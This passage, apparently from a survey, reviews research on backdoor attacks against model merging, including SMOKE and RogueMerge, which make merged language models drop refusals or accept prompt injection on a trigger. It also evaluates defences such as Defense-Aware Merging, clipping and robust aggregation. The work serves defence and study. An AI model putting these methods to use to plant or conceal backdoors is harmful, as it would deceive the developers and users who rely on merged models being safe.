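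Two studies that averaged models for the same task disagree about ordinary BadMerging. Zhang, Chi and colleagues report that its attack success rate stayed above 90% as the number of models grew, while Pawlak and colleagues measured 27.3% on CIFAR-100 with ten models. Part of the reason may be that Zhang, Chi and colleagues tuned the trigger to a model already trained for the task, while the inherent triggers of Pawlak and colleagues target the base model. The target classes also differed: on CIFAR-100, Zhang, Chi and colleagues normally used "aquarium fish", and Pawlak and colleagues averaged over five aquatic mammals. It is safer for a defender to plan for the higher figure.

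### Attacks on merged language models

In Arora and colleagues' experiments, merging with one benign model almost eliminated a backdoor that made a language model output a fixed malicious string. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with the same kind of goal who expects the merge. They fine-tuned three Llama 3 8B models with LoRA: a malicious one to recognise paraphrases (the MRPC dataset), and benign ones to match questions with answers (QNLI) and to detect hate speech in tweets.

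They merged the three models with task arithmetic, DARE, Model Breadcrumbs and DELLA. The last three drop part of each task vector. For comparison, they ran BadNets, an adapted version of BadMerging, and the attack from *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which is for attackers who only have the resources for LoRA training. The ranges in the table cover the four merge methods, and those for ASR also cover the three tasks. All figures are percentages.

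| Attack | ASR before merging | ASR after merging | MRPC accuracy after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.2–78.0 |
| BadNets | 100 | 0 | 68.2–69.4 |
| BadMerging, adapted | 0 | 0 | 66.8–67.2 |
| LoBAM, weaker setting | 100 | 0–0.4 | 53.4–54.6 |
| LoBAM, stronger setting | 100 | 100 | 50.0–50.6 |
| Merge Hijacking | 100 | 91.8–100 | 74.4–75.4 |

Merging removed the BadNets backdoor completely, so dilution again worked against an attacker who had not prepared for merging. The BadMerging row is not evidence about merging, because the adapted backdoor did not work even before the merge. LoBAM survived at its stronger setting, but its malicious model scored 0% on MRPC when used alone, so a defender who tested it on a few ordinary examples would have rejected it.

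Merge Hijacking is much harder to notice. Before merging, its malicious model and a clean one were both 80.8% accurate. After merging, the loss in accuracy was between 1.4 and 3.4 points, which a defender could easily attribute to interference between tasks. The backdoor also worked on QNLI and the tweets, although the attacker had no data for either task. Yuan and colleagues report similar success with Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B and merges that include real public models.

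The attack still had an easy goal, since the model only had to output one fixed word. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argue that most useful attacks on language models require longer text. Each word depends on the ones before it, so a small change in the weights can push the answer further and further from what the attacker wanted. When the researchers adapted LoBAM and Merge Hijacking to goals that require longer text, both performed poorly. The high figures for Merge Hijacking may therefore apply only to short, fixed outputs.

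Zhang, He and colleagues designed RogueMerge to prepare the malicious model for a wide range of possible merges instead of one. They tested it on more than 170 merged models with six merge methods, and report that it raised the success rate from 20% with earlier attacks to 100% for backdoors, and from 20% to 80% for jailbreaks. These are headline comparisons and should not be read as averages, but they show that generating free text does not protect a merged model.

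The test covered four threats: backdoors, jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in the input that override the user's) and extraction of the system prompt. By default, the last three need no secret trigger, because the malicious model makes the merged model more vulnerable to attack prompts already in circulation. A defender can measure this by trying such prompts on the merged model, and will see the same success rate as the attacker.

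Zhang, He and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that an attacker can make any of the three depend on a trigger. Ordinary attack prompts would then show nothing unusual, and the defender would have to find the trigger first.

### Backdoors that appear only after merging

In all the attacks so far, the malicious model contains a working backdoor from the start. The third assumption therefore still holds, and merging fails to remove the backdoor but does not create it. Two further attacks break this assumption as well.

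MergeBackdoor, which Wang and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2025, uses several models that behave harmlessly on their own but form a backdoored model when merged. In *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this attack as less realistic because the attacker must control all the models in the merge. It is still possible, since one person can publish related models under several accounts.

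Chen, Chen and colleagues removed this requirement with SMOKE, an attack that needs only one malicious model. The attacker publishes a language model that supposedly specialises in safety. It refuses harmful requests whether or not they contain the trigger, so it can pass a platform's security checks. A developer then merges it with other safe models from the same base, perhaps to make them safer. The merged model still refuses ordinary harmful requests, but answers those that contain the trigger.

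It seems odd that combining safe models should produce an unsafe one. Chen, Chen and colleagues explain it geometrically. Let θ_adv be the malicious model's weights and ν the total change that merging makes to them:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{adv}} + \nu, \qquad \|\nu\| \le \rho$$

With some weights, a model refuses harmful requests that contain the trigger, and with others it does not. A boundary separates the two. If the malicious model θ_adv is on the safe side and θ_merged is on the unsafe side, the straight line between them must cross the boundary, so θ_adv is at most ρ from the boundary. Conversely, if a merge moves the weights across the boundary at some point, a model placed just on the safe side of that point will be safe alone and unsafe after the merge.

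This proves that such a model can exist for a particular merge, but not that one model can work with many unknown partners, which is much harder. The case for SMOKE as a practical threat therefore depends on experiments. Chen, Chen and colleagues report that the attack worked with different language models and merge methods.

Writing out the change for a plain average of n models shows why the number of partners should matter:

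$$\nu = -\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\tau_{\text{adv}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \ne \text{adv}} \tau_i$$

Averaging two models halves the malicious update and adds half of the partner's. Averaging seven leaves only one-seventh of the malicious update, so the result is close to an average of the partners and should be safe if they are. Since the malicious model is also safe at full weight, the harm has to appear at intermediate coefficients.

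This reverses the usual advice for a defender with one suspect model and one partner of unknown origin. If the suspect is clean and the partner is a SMOKE model, deploying either one alone would be safe, but averaging them as a precaution could activate the backdoor. The risk should be greatest with few partners, which is also when dilution works least well against ordinary backdoors.

The defender therefore needs to suspect an unknown partner as much as the model it is supposed to clean, even if the partner passes a scan. A partner that the defender has trained, or that comes from a trusted publisher, avoids the problem. If neither is available, the defender has to test the merged model itself, because tests of the ingredients may not reveal the backdoor. The defender might get an earlier warning by adding half of a partner's task vector to the base model and testing the result, but would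 still have to find the trigger.

### Where the attacks weaken

Assuming a single malicious model simplifies the experiments, but real attackers could contribute several, so the published results may understate the danger. Other experimental conditions, however, favour the attacker.

Most of the BadMerging experiments used task arithmetic with a fixed coefficient of 0.3, so adding partners did not reduce the malicious model's coefficient. The on-task ASR still fell from 100% with two models to 92.5% with eight, and the off-task ASR fell from 97.2% to 93.8%, so the partners for other tasks evidently interfere with the backdoor a little.

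The ASR also depends on the model's size and the attacker's target, but neither lowers it enough to make a merged model safe to deploy. With ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP with more than three times as many parameters, off-task attacks had an ASR between 79.0% and 88.4%, while on-task attacks still reached at least 94.5%. Pawlak and colleagues also found the larger model more resistant, and suspect the reason is that it divides images into smaller patches. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues chose a different Acura as the off-task target, the ASR fell from 96.3% to 86.8%.

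It is less certain that a prepared attacker can defeat merging in text classifiers, where Arora and colleagues had their clearest successes. The evidence that a prepared attacker's backdoor can survive averaging with many same-task partners comes from CLIP image models, and Pawlak and colleagues say that its relevance to language models remains to be explored. An attacker can adjust the pixels of a patch almost freely, but a text trigger has to consist of actual words, which may make inherent triggers harder to find. The failure of the adapted BadMerging attack on Llama 3 also suggests that text is harder to attack, though a single poor adaptation is weak evidence. Merge Hijacking shows that text backdoors can survive a merge of three models for different tasks, where the partners give little support to the right answer. It is not yet known whether one could also survive merging with five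 partners trained for the suspect model's own task.

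## Masking suspicious parameters during a multi-task merge

A developer who merges six models for six different tasks cannot drop a suspicious one, or sharply cut its coefficient, without losing its skill. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proposes Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), which keeps every model in the merge but restores the base model's values for individual parameters that seem to carry a backdoor.

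### Backdoor succession and backdoor transfer

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on six image tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), car models (Cars), textures (DTD) and two sets of aerial and satellite images (RESISC45 and EuroSAT). They made a clean and a backdoored model for each task, inserting the backdoors mostly with TrojViT, an attack on vision transformers that uses image patches as triggers. Their main experiment used backdoored models for RESISC45 and EuroSAT and clean models for the other four tasks.

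They describe two effects. In backdoor succession, the merged model inherits a backdoor on the attacker's own task. In backdoor transfer, the ASR also rises on tasks whose models were clean. (Pawlak and colleagues use "backdoor transfer" to mean the way one backdoor vector strengthens or weakens another attack.) The table gives the results for existing merge methods, in percent.

| Method | EuroSAT ASR (backdoored) | RESISC45 ASR (backdoored) | SVHN ASR (clean) | SVHN accuracy |
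|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model alone | 100.0 | 98.4 | 36.2 | 96.3 |
| Plain averaging | 100.0 | 86.2 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 100.0 | 85.7 | 73.1 | 67.8 |
| TIES | 100.0 | 98.8 | 49.6 | 85.1 |
| Fisher merging | 94.6 | 24.5 | 62.2 | 78.4 |
| RegMean | 97.0 | 58.9 | 42.7 | 92.9 |
| AdaMerging, by layer | 91.5 | 54.9 | 38.2 | 92.5 |

Succession is easy to see. TrojViT does not prepare a backdoor for merging, yet no method brought the EuroSAT ASR below 91%.

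The evidence for transfer is weaker than it looks. SVHN's ASR is highest where its accuracy is lowest, and a merged model that has lost much of its accuracy on house numbers should be easier to mislead with any patch. The trigger also misleads a clean SVHN model 36.2% of the time, although that model classifies 96.3% of ordinary images correctly. To separate transfer from the ordinary damage from merging, we would need the ASR of a merge of six clean models, but Yang and colleagues compare the merged model with individual clean models instead.

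Their other experiments varied which models had backdoors, so they allow an indirect check. The next table shows the ASR under plain averaging on tasks whose own model was clean. Each of the last four columns is labeled with the models that had backdoors.

| Task | Clean model alone | DTD | RESISC45, EuroSAT | SVHN, DTD | MNIST, Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 24.4 | 83.6 | – | 83.5 | 85.6 |
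| RESISC45 | 42.1 | 18.3 | – | 18.6 | 15.7 |
| SVHN | 36.2 | 72.0 | 73.2 | – | 89.4 |
| MNIST | 20.8 | 36.8 | 36.1 | 60.9 | – |

EuroSAT's ASR was about 84% whichever other models had backdoors, so most of its rise probably comes from merging itself and would occur without an attacker. RESISC45's ASR fell by more than half in every merge. But for the two digit tasks, SVHN's ASR was 16 points higher when the MNIST model had a backdoor, and MNIST's was 24 points higher when the SVHN model had one. This looks like backdoors transferring between tasks, which fits Yang and colleagues' explanation that a backdoor spreads through parameters that several tasks share. On this evidence, though, it spreads between closely related tasks and hardly at all between satellite images and textures.

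Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect across tasks, using the share of predictions that a trigger changes to any other class. For BadMerging's trigger, this share averaged 55.6% over the other five tasks in the individual models and 69.6% after a merge with a malicious CIFAR-100 model aimed at the Cars task. For LoBAM it rose from 40.0% to 59.0%, and for BadMerging on another set of tasks it rose from 32.3% to 88.1%. This comparison has the same gap as the earlier one. The largest rise in the LoBAM experiment was on traffic signs, from 21.3% to 90.4%, but merging also reduced accuracy on those signs from 89.8% to 33.9%.

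### How Defense-Aware Merging chooses what to reset

A mask is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each parameter. Multiplying a task vector by the mask keeps the changes where the mask is 1 and resets parameters to their base values where it is 0. DAM applies the same mask to every task vector, so the defender doesn't have to identify the malicious model, but resetting a parameter discards what all six models had learned there. As with any merge, the defender has to trust the base model.

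Yang and colleagues describe two masks. The Task-Shared mask, M₁, is meant to find parameters that several tasks compete over, so that resetting them reduces interference. The Backdoor-Detection mask, M₂, is meant to find parameters connected with a backdoor. A change survives in full only where both masks are 1. Writing θ(M) for the model merged from masked task vectors, the objective is

$$\min_{M_1,M_2}\sum_i\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\theta(M_1),D_i\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(\theta(M_1\odot M_2),D_i+\Delta_i\big)\Big]$$

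Here Dᵢ is a set of unlabelled images for task i, and Δᵢ is a perturbation of those images that stands in for the unknown trigger. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and a larger α puts more weight on safety. The loss is the entropy of the model's predictions, averaged over the N images:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{c}p_c(x)\log p_c(x)$$

where p_c(x) is the probability that the model gives to class c. Entropy is low when the model is confident, and computing it needs no labels. AdaMerging tunes its coefficients in the same way.

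In practice there is only one mask. Yang and colleagues set M₁ equal to M₂ to make the problem easier to solve, so the program learns a single mask from both losses. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a mask, apply it to all the task vectors, and rescale them.
2. Merge the models and adjust the merging coefficients to lower the loss on ordinary images.
3. Starting from zero, adjust each task's perturbation to lower the loss on perturbed images.
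4. On a new batch, adjust the mask to lower the sum of the two losses.

Each mask entry depends on a learned score x and a random number u between 0 and 1:

$$m=\sigma\!\left(\frac{x+\log\frac{u}{1-u}}{T}\right)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and T controls how sharply it does so. All scores start at zero, so every parameter starts with the same chance of being kept. With T at 0.5 and u at 0.5, a score of 2 gives a mask value of 0.98 and a score of −2 gives 0.02. The randomness lets the program try different masks while it learns.

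Suppose two models have task vectors A = (0.6, −0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and B = (0.3, 0.6, 0, 0.9), and B's backdoor is in the fourth parameter. With coefficients of 0.5, the merged update is (0.45, 0.15, 0.15, 0.6). A mask of (1, 1, 1, 0) sets the fourth entry of both vectors to zero. DAM then divides the remaining entries by the mask's average value, 0.75, to make up for what it removed, and the merged update becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0).

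Masking removed the backdoor, but it also removed A's useful change of 0.3 to the same parameter. Rescaling increased the other changes by a third. If the mask had missed part of the backdoor in the second parameter, rescaling would have strengthened that part too.

### Simulating a trigger nobody has seen

DAM searches for suspicious parameters using a finding from earlier work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a model. In a backdoored model, but not in a clean one, adversarial examples tend to produce internal features similar to those of triggered images. A perturbation found by optimisation could therefore substitute for the real trigger, and the parameters most sensitive to it would be the suspicious ones. DAM learns one perturbation per task and adds it to all of that task's images.

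The published algorithm's use of this idea has a problem. Adversarial training normally changes the input to raise the model's loss and changes the model to lower it. In DAM, the perturbation and the mask both lower the same loss, entropy, which measures confidence rather than correctness. If a two-class model responds to a trigger by giving the attacker's target a probability of 99%, its entropy is 0.06. A repaired model that gives the correct class 80% has an entropy of 0.50, so the loss favours the backdoored response.

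The published algorithm's objective does not directly reward the right answer on a perturbed image, though the released code may differ. Removing parameters and rescaling the rest could still weaken a backdoor, but the formulas give no reason why the mask would selectively remove the backdoor.

The accompanying theorem does not fill the gap either. It shows that a Pareto front exists, meaning a set of masks for which no other mask is better on both performance and safety, but this places no limit on the ASR. The argument that DAM converges to such a mask also assumes convex losses, which neural networks do not have.

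The method is fairly fast, taking 35 minutes to merge six models on a single V100 graphics processor, compared with 29 minutes for an ordinary learned merge and 44 to 49 minutes for that merge followed by a separate repair. It needs unlabelled images for every task, whereas the separate repairs need labels. Yang and colleagues took the images from the test sets, so a developer whose images match the eventual inputs less closely may get worse results.

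### Comparison with ordinary merging

The next table gives their main results in percent. "Attacked" is the average ASR over tasks whose models had backdoors, and "all" is the average over all six tasks. Concrete is a merge method that learns a shared mask only to reduce interference, and SAU repairs the merged model by retraining it on adversarial examples.

| Method | Accuracy, two backdoored | ASR, attacked | ASR, all | Accuracy, four backdoored | ASR, attacked | ASR, all |
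|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models, unmerged | 91.2 | 33.2 | 24.8 | 91.2 | 22.4 | 24.8 |
| Plain averaging | 71.5 | 93.1 | 53.8 | 71.9 | 75.5 | 68.9 |
| Fisher merging | 76.3 | 59.6 | 38.9 | 73.3 | 67.6 | 64.1 |
| AdaMerging, by layer | 85.5 | 73.2 | 37.1 | 85.6 | 41.6 | 40.7 |
| Concrete, by layer | 85.9 | 70.8 | 37.7 | 86.6 | 44.5 | 44.8 |
| SAU | 85.7 | 73.0 | 37.1 | 86.0 | 38.9 | 39.5 |
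| DAM | 85.2 | 64.5 | 35.8 | 85.9 | 34.0 | 36.1 |

Yang and colleagues claim that DAM lowers the ASR by 2 to 10 points while reducing accuracy by about 1%. This roughly matches the comparison with Concrete, the most accurate alternative. DAM's ASR over all tasks was 1.9 points lower with two backdoored models and 8.8 points lower with four, and its accuracy was 0.7 points lower in both cases. SAU came closer to DAM with four backdoored models, where its ASR was 3.5 points higher. With two, Fisher merging had a lower ASR than DAM on the attacked tasks, but its accuracy was nine points lower.

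Most of the improvement over plain averaging came from learning a coefficient for each layer, which AdaMerging already does. With four backdoored models, AdaMerging lowered the ASR on the attacked tasks from 75.5% to 41.6%, and DAM lowered it by another 7.6 points. When only the DTD model had a backdoor, its ASR was 72.4% with plain averaging, 29.6% with AdaMerging and 24.3% with DAM, close to the 22.8% of a clean DTD model. AdaMerging is unlikely to help as much against an attacker who prepares for the merge, since BadMerging remained almost as effective against it.

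An average over six tasks can also hide a backdoor that still works on one of them. On the larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, DAM's average ASR was 20.1%, below the 22.9% of the clean individual models. But EuroSAT's ASR was still 43.2%, compared with 16.6% for a clean EuroSAT model. The average was low mainly because MNIST's ASR had dropped from 44.5% to 14.5%.

Merging changes the ASR even on clean tasks, so the fairest baseline for a task is a merge by the same method in which that task's model is clean. The three merges with backdoors in other tasks' models provide this baseline. All figures here are ASRs, in percent, for the smaller CLIP model.

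| Method | RESISC45, clean | RESISC45, backdoored | EuroSAT, clean | EuroSAT, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 15.7–18.6 | 86.2 | 83.5–85.6 | 100.0 |
| AdaMerging, by layer | 12.0–13.3 | 54.9 | 59.2–60.8 | 91.5 |
| DAM | 10.1–14.0 | 43.4 | 39.5–57.5 | 85.6 |

DAM weakens backdoor succession, but much of it remains. Compared with a merge that uses a clean RESISC45 model, the backdoor still adds about 30 points on RESISC45, and on EuroSAT it adds at least 28. DAM's 43.4% on RESISC45 looks like a complete success if it is compared instead with the 42.1% of a clean individual model.

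DAM did not reduce backdoor transfer in the experiment that Yang and colleagues use to introduce the effect. The attack success rate on SVHN was 47.1% with DAM, compared with 38.2% with AdaMerging and 44.7% with Concrete.

The results were similar when the RESISC45 model carried a different attack, BadViT. DAM left an ASR of 58.2% on the two attacked tasks, compared with 61.8% for SAU and 66.1% for Concrete. The backdoored models in all these experiments were also rather inaccurate. The clean DTD model was 78.7% accurate and the backdoored one 61.5%, so a developer who checked each contribution's accuracy might have rejected some of these models before merging.

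### Ablations and extra clean models

Yang and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. The ASRs are averages over all six tasks.

| Parts used | Accuracy, two backdoored | ASR | Accuracy, four backdoored | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mask | 85.5 | 37.1 | 85.6 | 40.7 |
| Task-Shared only | 85.9 | 37.7 | 86.6 | 44.8 |
| Backdoor-Detection only | 80.3 | 37.0 | 80.2 | 40.1 |
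| Both | 85.2 | 35.8 | 85.9 | 36.1 |

By itself, the part designed to find backdoors lowered the ASR by less than a point and accuracy by more than five points. For this row Yang and colleagues describe tuning AdaMerging's coefficients on perturbed images, so it may not have involved a mask at all. The combination was better than either part, clearly so with four backdoored models. With two, it was 1.3 points better than using neither mask, and without repeated runs it is hard to tell whether that difference is more than chance.

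Yang and colleagues lowered the attack success rate (ASR) much more by adding a second, clean model for each attacked task. With two backdoored models and two added clean ones, the ASR was 29.5% for averaging and 24.5% for DAM. With four of each, it was 33.6% for averaging and 27.1% for DAM. Averaging with the added models had a lower ASR than DAM without them, and DAM with them came close to the 24.8% average for the individual clean models.

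Accuracy under averaging rose from 71.5% to 83.8% when two models were added to the merge, which is more than we would expect from a plain average of eight models. Yang and colleagues may have averaged the models for each task first and then used a better merge method. Even so, a developer who can find a second independent model for a suspicious task should probably add it before learning a mask.

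Yang and colleagues also tested DAM against BadMerging and concluded that it defends against the attack. Adding BadMerging raised the average ASR from 35.8% to 36.4% with two backdoored models and from 36.1% to 37.1% with four. These are again averages over six tasks, in merges where other backdoors still worked. The paper does not give the success rate of BadMerging's own trigger on its target class, the figure that matters to an attacker, so the test is weak support for using DAM against a prepared attacker.

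### Reliance on simulated triggers and classifier outputs

Simulated triggers may not represent those of a prepared attacker. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings of a substantial gap between adversarial examples and real triggered inputs, and warn that directly substituting one for the other can damage ordinary accuracy. They do not include DAM in their comparison of defences, but they do include SAU, and Yang and colleagues cite the work behind SAU to support their own simulated triggers. On a merged model attacked with LoBAM, SAU lowered the ASR on the target task from 86.1% to 7.3%. Against BadMerging, it lowered the ASR only from 98.4% to 63.0%, and average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 47.0%. DAM uses its perturbations differently and could do better, but these results show that a method of this kind can work against one attack and fail against another.

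DAM's need for classifier outputs is a firmer limit. In *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider DAM the closest existing method to their own defence for merging image generators. They did not run it as a baseline because its mask is trained to lower the entropy of class probabilities, and an unconditional diffusion model, which turns noise into images without a prompt or label, does not produce any. Adapting DAM would require redefining the perturbation, the mask's objective and the way the sources are modified. Their own method instead scores blocks of each source model and shrinks the suspicious ones towards the base model.

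## Lowering the weight of a suspicious source model

Defense-Aware Merging resets parameters in every model, including the clean ones. A defender who knew which model was backdoored could lower that model's coefficient and leave the others unchanged. The simplest way to look for the backdoored model is to compare the task vectors and suspect any that differ sharply from the rest. DiffSafeMerge also runs the models on test inputs and measures how each part of each model responds.

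A model with a low coefficient contributes little of its skill to the merge, so a defender who wrongly suspects a clean model loses most of its benefit. Zhang, He and colleagues found that their RogueMerge attack stayed effective at coefficients from 0.25 to 0.4, and they note that developers rarely go as low as 0.1 because of this loss of skill. A defender therefore needs fairly good evidence against a model before cutting its coefficient far enough to weaken an attack.

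### Rules from federated learning

In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own data, and a server combines their updates, usually over many rounds. The server has no access to the data, and some participants may be untrustworthy, so researchers have designed methods for combining updates that tolerate a few malicious ones.

Averaging does not tolerate any. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, showed that one participant can control the result of any linear combination. If the server adds up the updates τᵢ with coefficients λᵢ, a participant who knows the other updates can force any result u by sending

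$$\tau_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(u-\sum_{i<n}\lambda_i\tau_i\Big)$$

Plain averaging and task arithmetic are both linear combinations. An attacker who publishes a model before the merge normally doesn't know the other task vectors, so this exact attack is unlikely. But the result shows a weakness of averaging, which shrinks every update by the same factor and puts no limit on a very large one.

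Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which picks the update that is closest to its neighbours. If at most f of the n updates are malicious, the score of update i is

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|\tau_i-\tau_j\|^2$$

where Nᵢ contains the n − f − 2 updates nearest to τᵢ. Krum returns the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The score leaves out distant updates because two colluding attackers could otherwise win, with one sending an extreme update that drags the centre away and the other sending an update at the new centre. The proof requires n > 2f + 2, so Krum needs at least five models to tolerate one attacker and seven to tolerate two. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring updates. Practitioners often prefer it, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one.

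Other rules treat each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. For parameter k they are

$$g_k^{\text{med}}=\text{median}\{\tau_{1k},\dots,\tau_{nk}\}, \qquad g_k^{\text{trim}}=\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{x\in U_k}x$$

where U_k contains the values that remain after removing the largest and the smallest share β. With five models and β at 0.2, the trimmed mean drops one value at each end. The table works through three cases.

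| Five changes to one parameter | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.45 and a malicious 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.45 and a malicious 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 and an honest 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The honest values in the first two rows average 0.25. A malicious change of 2.0 more than doubles the plain average but hardly affects the results of the other two rules. A malicious change of 0.4 lies inside the honest range, and the trimmed mean then does no better than plain averaging.

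FLAME, a defence from 2022, combines several of these ideas. As *SABRE-FL* (2025) summarises it, FLAME clusters the updates to separate benign from malicious ones, clips those it keeps, and adds noise. The clustering compares the angles between updates, and the clipping limit is the median length S. Written for task vectors, the result is

$$\tau_{\text{merged}}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K}\min\!\Big(1,\frac{S}{\|\tau_i\|}\Big)\tau_i+\xi$$

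where K is the set of updates that the clustering accepts and ξ is random noise, meant to drown out whatever remains of a backdoor. Clipping alone would be a sensible precaution in a merge, for the same reason that Yoshida and colleagues recommend shrinking long task vectors.

### Few sources, and honest models that disagree

Federated systems can have many participants, while most of the merges described so far combined two to ten models. The median of two models is their average, so it cannot exclude a backdoored one. The median of four values is the average of the middle two, which is the same as a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), which used four participants, both methods lowered a backdoor's attack success rate from 94.9% to 49.8%. Krum lowered it to 6.4%, although four participants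 are too few for Blanchard and colleagues' proof to apply.

Krum's success there would be harder to repeat in a merge. A federated server can select a different participant's update in each round, so the shared model still learns from many of them. A merge happens once, and Krum would return one of the contributed models unchanged. If six models each did a different task, five of those skills would be lost. Multi-Krum would keep more skills, but it would still lose the skills of every model it left out.

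The median and trimmed mean have a related problem, shown in the last row of the table. If only one model's task requires changing a parameter, both rules remove the change. They use only the values, so they can't distinguish an honest specialist model from an attacker's. Real task vectors rarely contain exact zeros, but those for different tasks are almost unrelated, so the rules have hardly any common update to recover. TIES, by contrast, would keep the lone change of 0.9 at full strength.

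A robustness proof does not solve this, because such proofs measure an attacker's influence relative to the differences among honest updates. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a result for a slightly adapted Krum that needs only f < n/2, so three models are enough to tolerate one attacker. The guarantee has the form

$$\|\tau_{\text{merged}}-\bar\tau\|^2\le\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\tau_i-\bar\tau\|^2, \qquad \kappa=6\Big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\Big)$$

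where τ̄ is the average of the honest updates.

Suppose a merge has five honest task vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and one malicious vector. Then κ is 7.5, the honest average has a length of 0.45, and the formula allows an error of up to 2.45. Returning the base model unchanged would give an error of only 0.45. Yin and colleagues note more generally that a rule that always outputs zero is immune to attackers but statistically useless.

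These rules should work better for merging models for the same task. Pawlak and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.55 between such models, which lowers the allowed error to 1.64 and gives the honest average a length of 0.80. The guarantee is still weaker than the one for returning the base model, but it describes the worst case, and the rules may do much better in practice.

Yin and colleagues also analysed a method close to a same-task merge. Each participant trains a complete model, and the server takes the median of the results in a single round. For simple quadratic losses, they proved that the error is at most of order

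$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}+\frac{1}{n}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where m is the number of participants, α is the malicious share, and n here means the number of training examples per participant. The attackers' contribution, α/√n, shrinks as the participants get more data, because honest models trained on the same kind of data converge on the same solution. Models for different tasks do not, however much data they have. Fine-tuned neural networks do not satisfy the convexity assumption either.

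### Malicious updates inside the honest range

These rules can remove an attack only if it makes the update unusual. According to *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), Krum depends heavily on honest updates forming a dense cluster. If they are scattered, a malicious update can easily go undetected.

The length of a task vector is easy to check, but an attacker can easily keep it in the normal range. In the *LoBAM* experiments, benign models were at an average distance of 61.82 from the base model. A malicious model at one working setting was at 57.03, so a limit on length would have flagged the benign models first. Distances became conspicuous, up to 158.45, only at much stronger settings, where the extra strength no longer improved the attack. *LoBAM* also reports that 60 benign and 20 malicious models looked the same when t-SNE was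 used to compress a layer to three dimensions for plotting. This is weaker evidence, since the compression may hide a difference that a better test would find.

Attackers who know the rule can do even better. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) defeated Krum with one malicious participant and FLAME with two out of twenty, while preserving accuracy on ordinary inputs. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of federated backdoors, found that no robust aggregation rule could reliably stop attacks with optimised triggers. With fixed triggers, the median and trimmed mean failed against attackers who contributed in many rounds, but did better against a single, enlarged contribution. Krum did better against repeated contributions and failed when several enlarged updates arrived together, because they were far from the honest updates but close to one another.

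A merge resembles the single-round case, so Krum is a concern if several sources may share an origin. The attackers might not need to cooperate, because backdoor vectors built from the same weakness in the base model tend to be similar.

### Tests on one-off merges

No published study appears to have tested Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or the complete FLAME procedure on a one-off merge of backdoored fine-tuned models. Zhang, Chi and colleagues tested trigger detectors, pruning and an input filter against BadMerging, but no robust aggregation rule. *Towards One-shot Federated Learning* (2025), a survey of systems with a single round of communication, mentions a 2024 framework that combines anomaly detection with aggregation to remove backdoors. This comes closer, but the framework is designed for federated participants rather than models from a public repository.

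*Self-supervised Normality Learning and Divergence Vector-guided Model Merging* (2025) uses robust statistics to lower the weight of outlier models, though its purpose is to handle small or biased datasets, not backdoors. It combines models that hospitals trained separately to detect heart defects in fetal ultrasound videos. It finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the models, and gives each model a weight of exp(−λd), where d is its distance from that point. With λ at 1, models at distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 would receive 45%, 45% and 10% of the total weight. An attacker could keep a high weight by keeping the backdoored model close to the median.

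Zhang, He and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, having tested parts of these defences against RogueMerge. They clipped the task vectors at three thresholds before merging Llama 3 8B models with task arithmetic. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The utility column applies to the backdoor experiment, and the last row gives the range over familiar and new kinds of prompt.

| Clipping threshold | Backdoor | Utility | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | System prompt extraction |
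|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 132 | 49.0 | 69.8 | 78.0 |
| 1.5 | 80.0 | 130 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 67.7 |
| 1.0 | 40.5 | 123 | 44.0 | 40.3 | 68.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 112 | 36.7 | 29.5 | 66.0 |
| Clean merge, no clipping | 0 | 123 | 33–34 | 3–18 | 6–9 |

Removing the backdoor completely lowered utility from 132 to 112, a trade-off the paper calls prohibitive. The loss is large, but some developers would accept it to get rid of a backdoor. At a clipping threshold of 1.0, the merged model was as useful as an unclipped merge of clean models, but the backdoor still worked on 40.5% of prompts.

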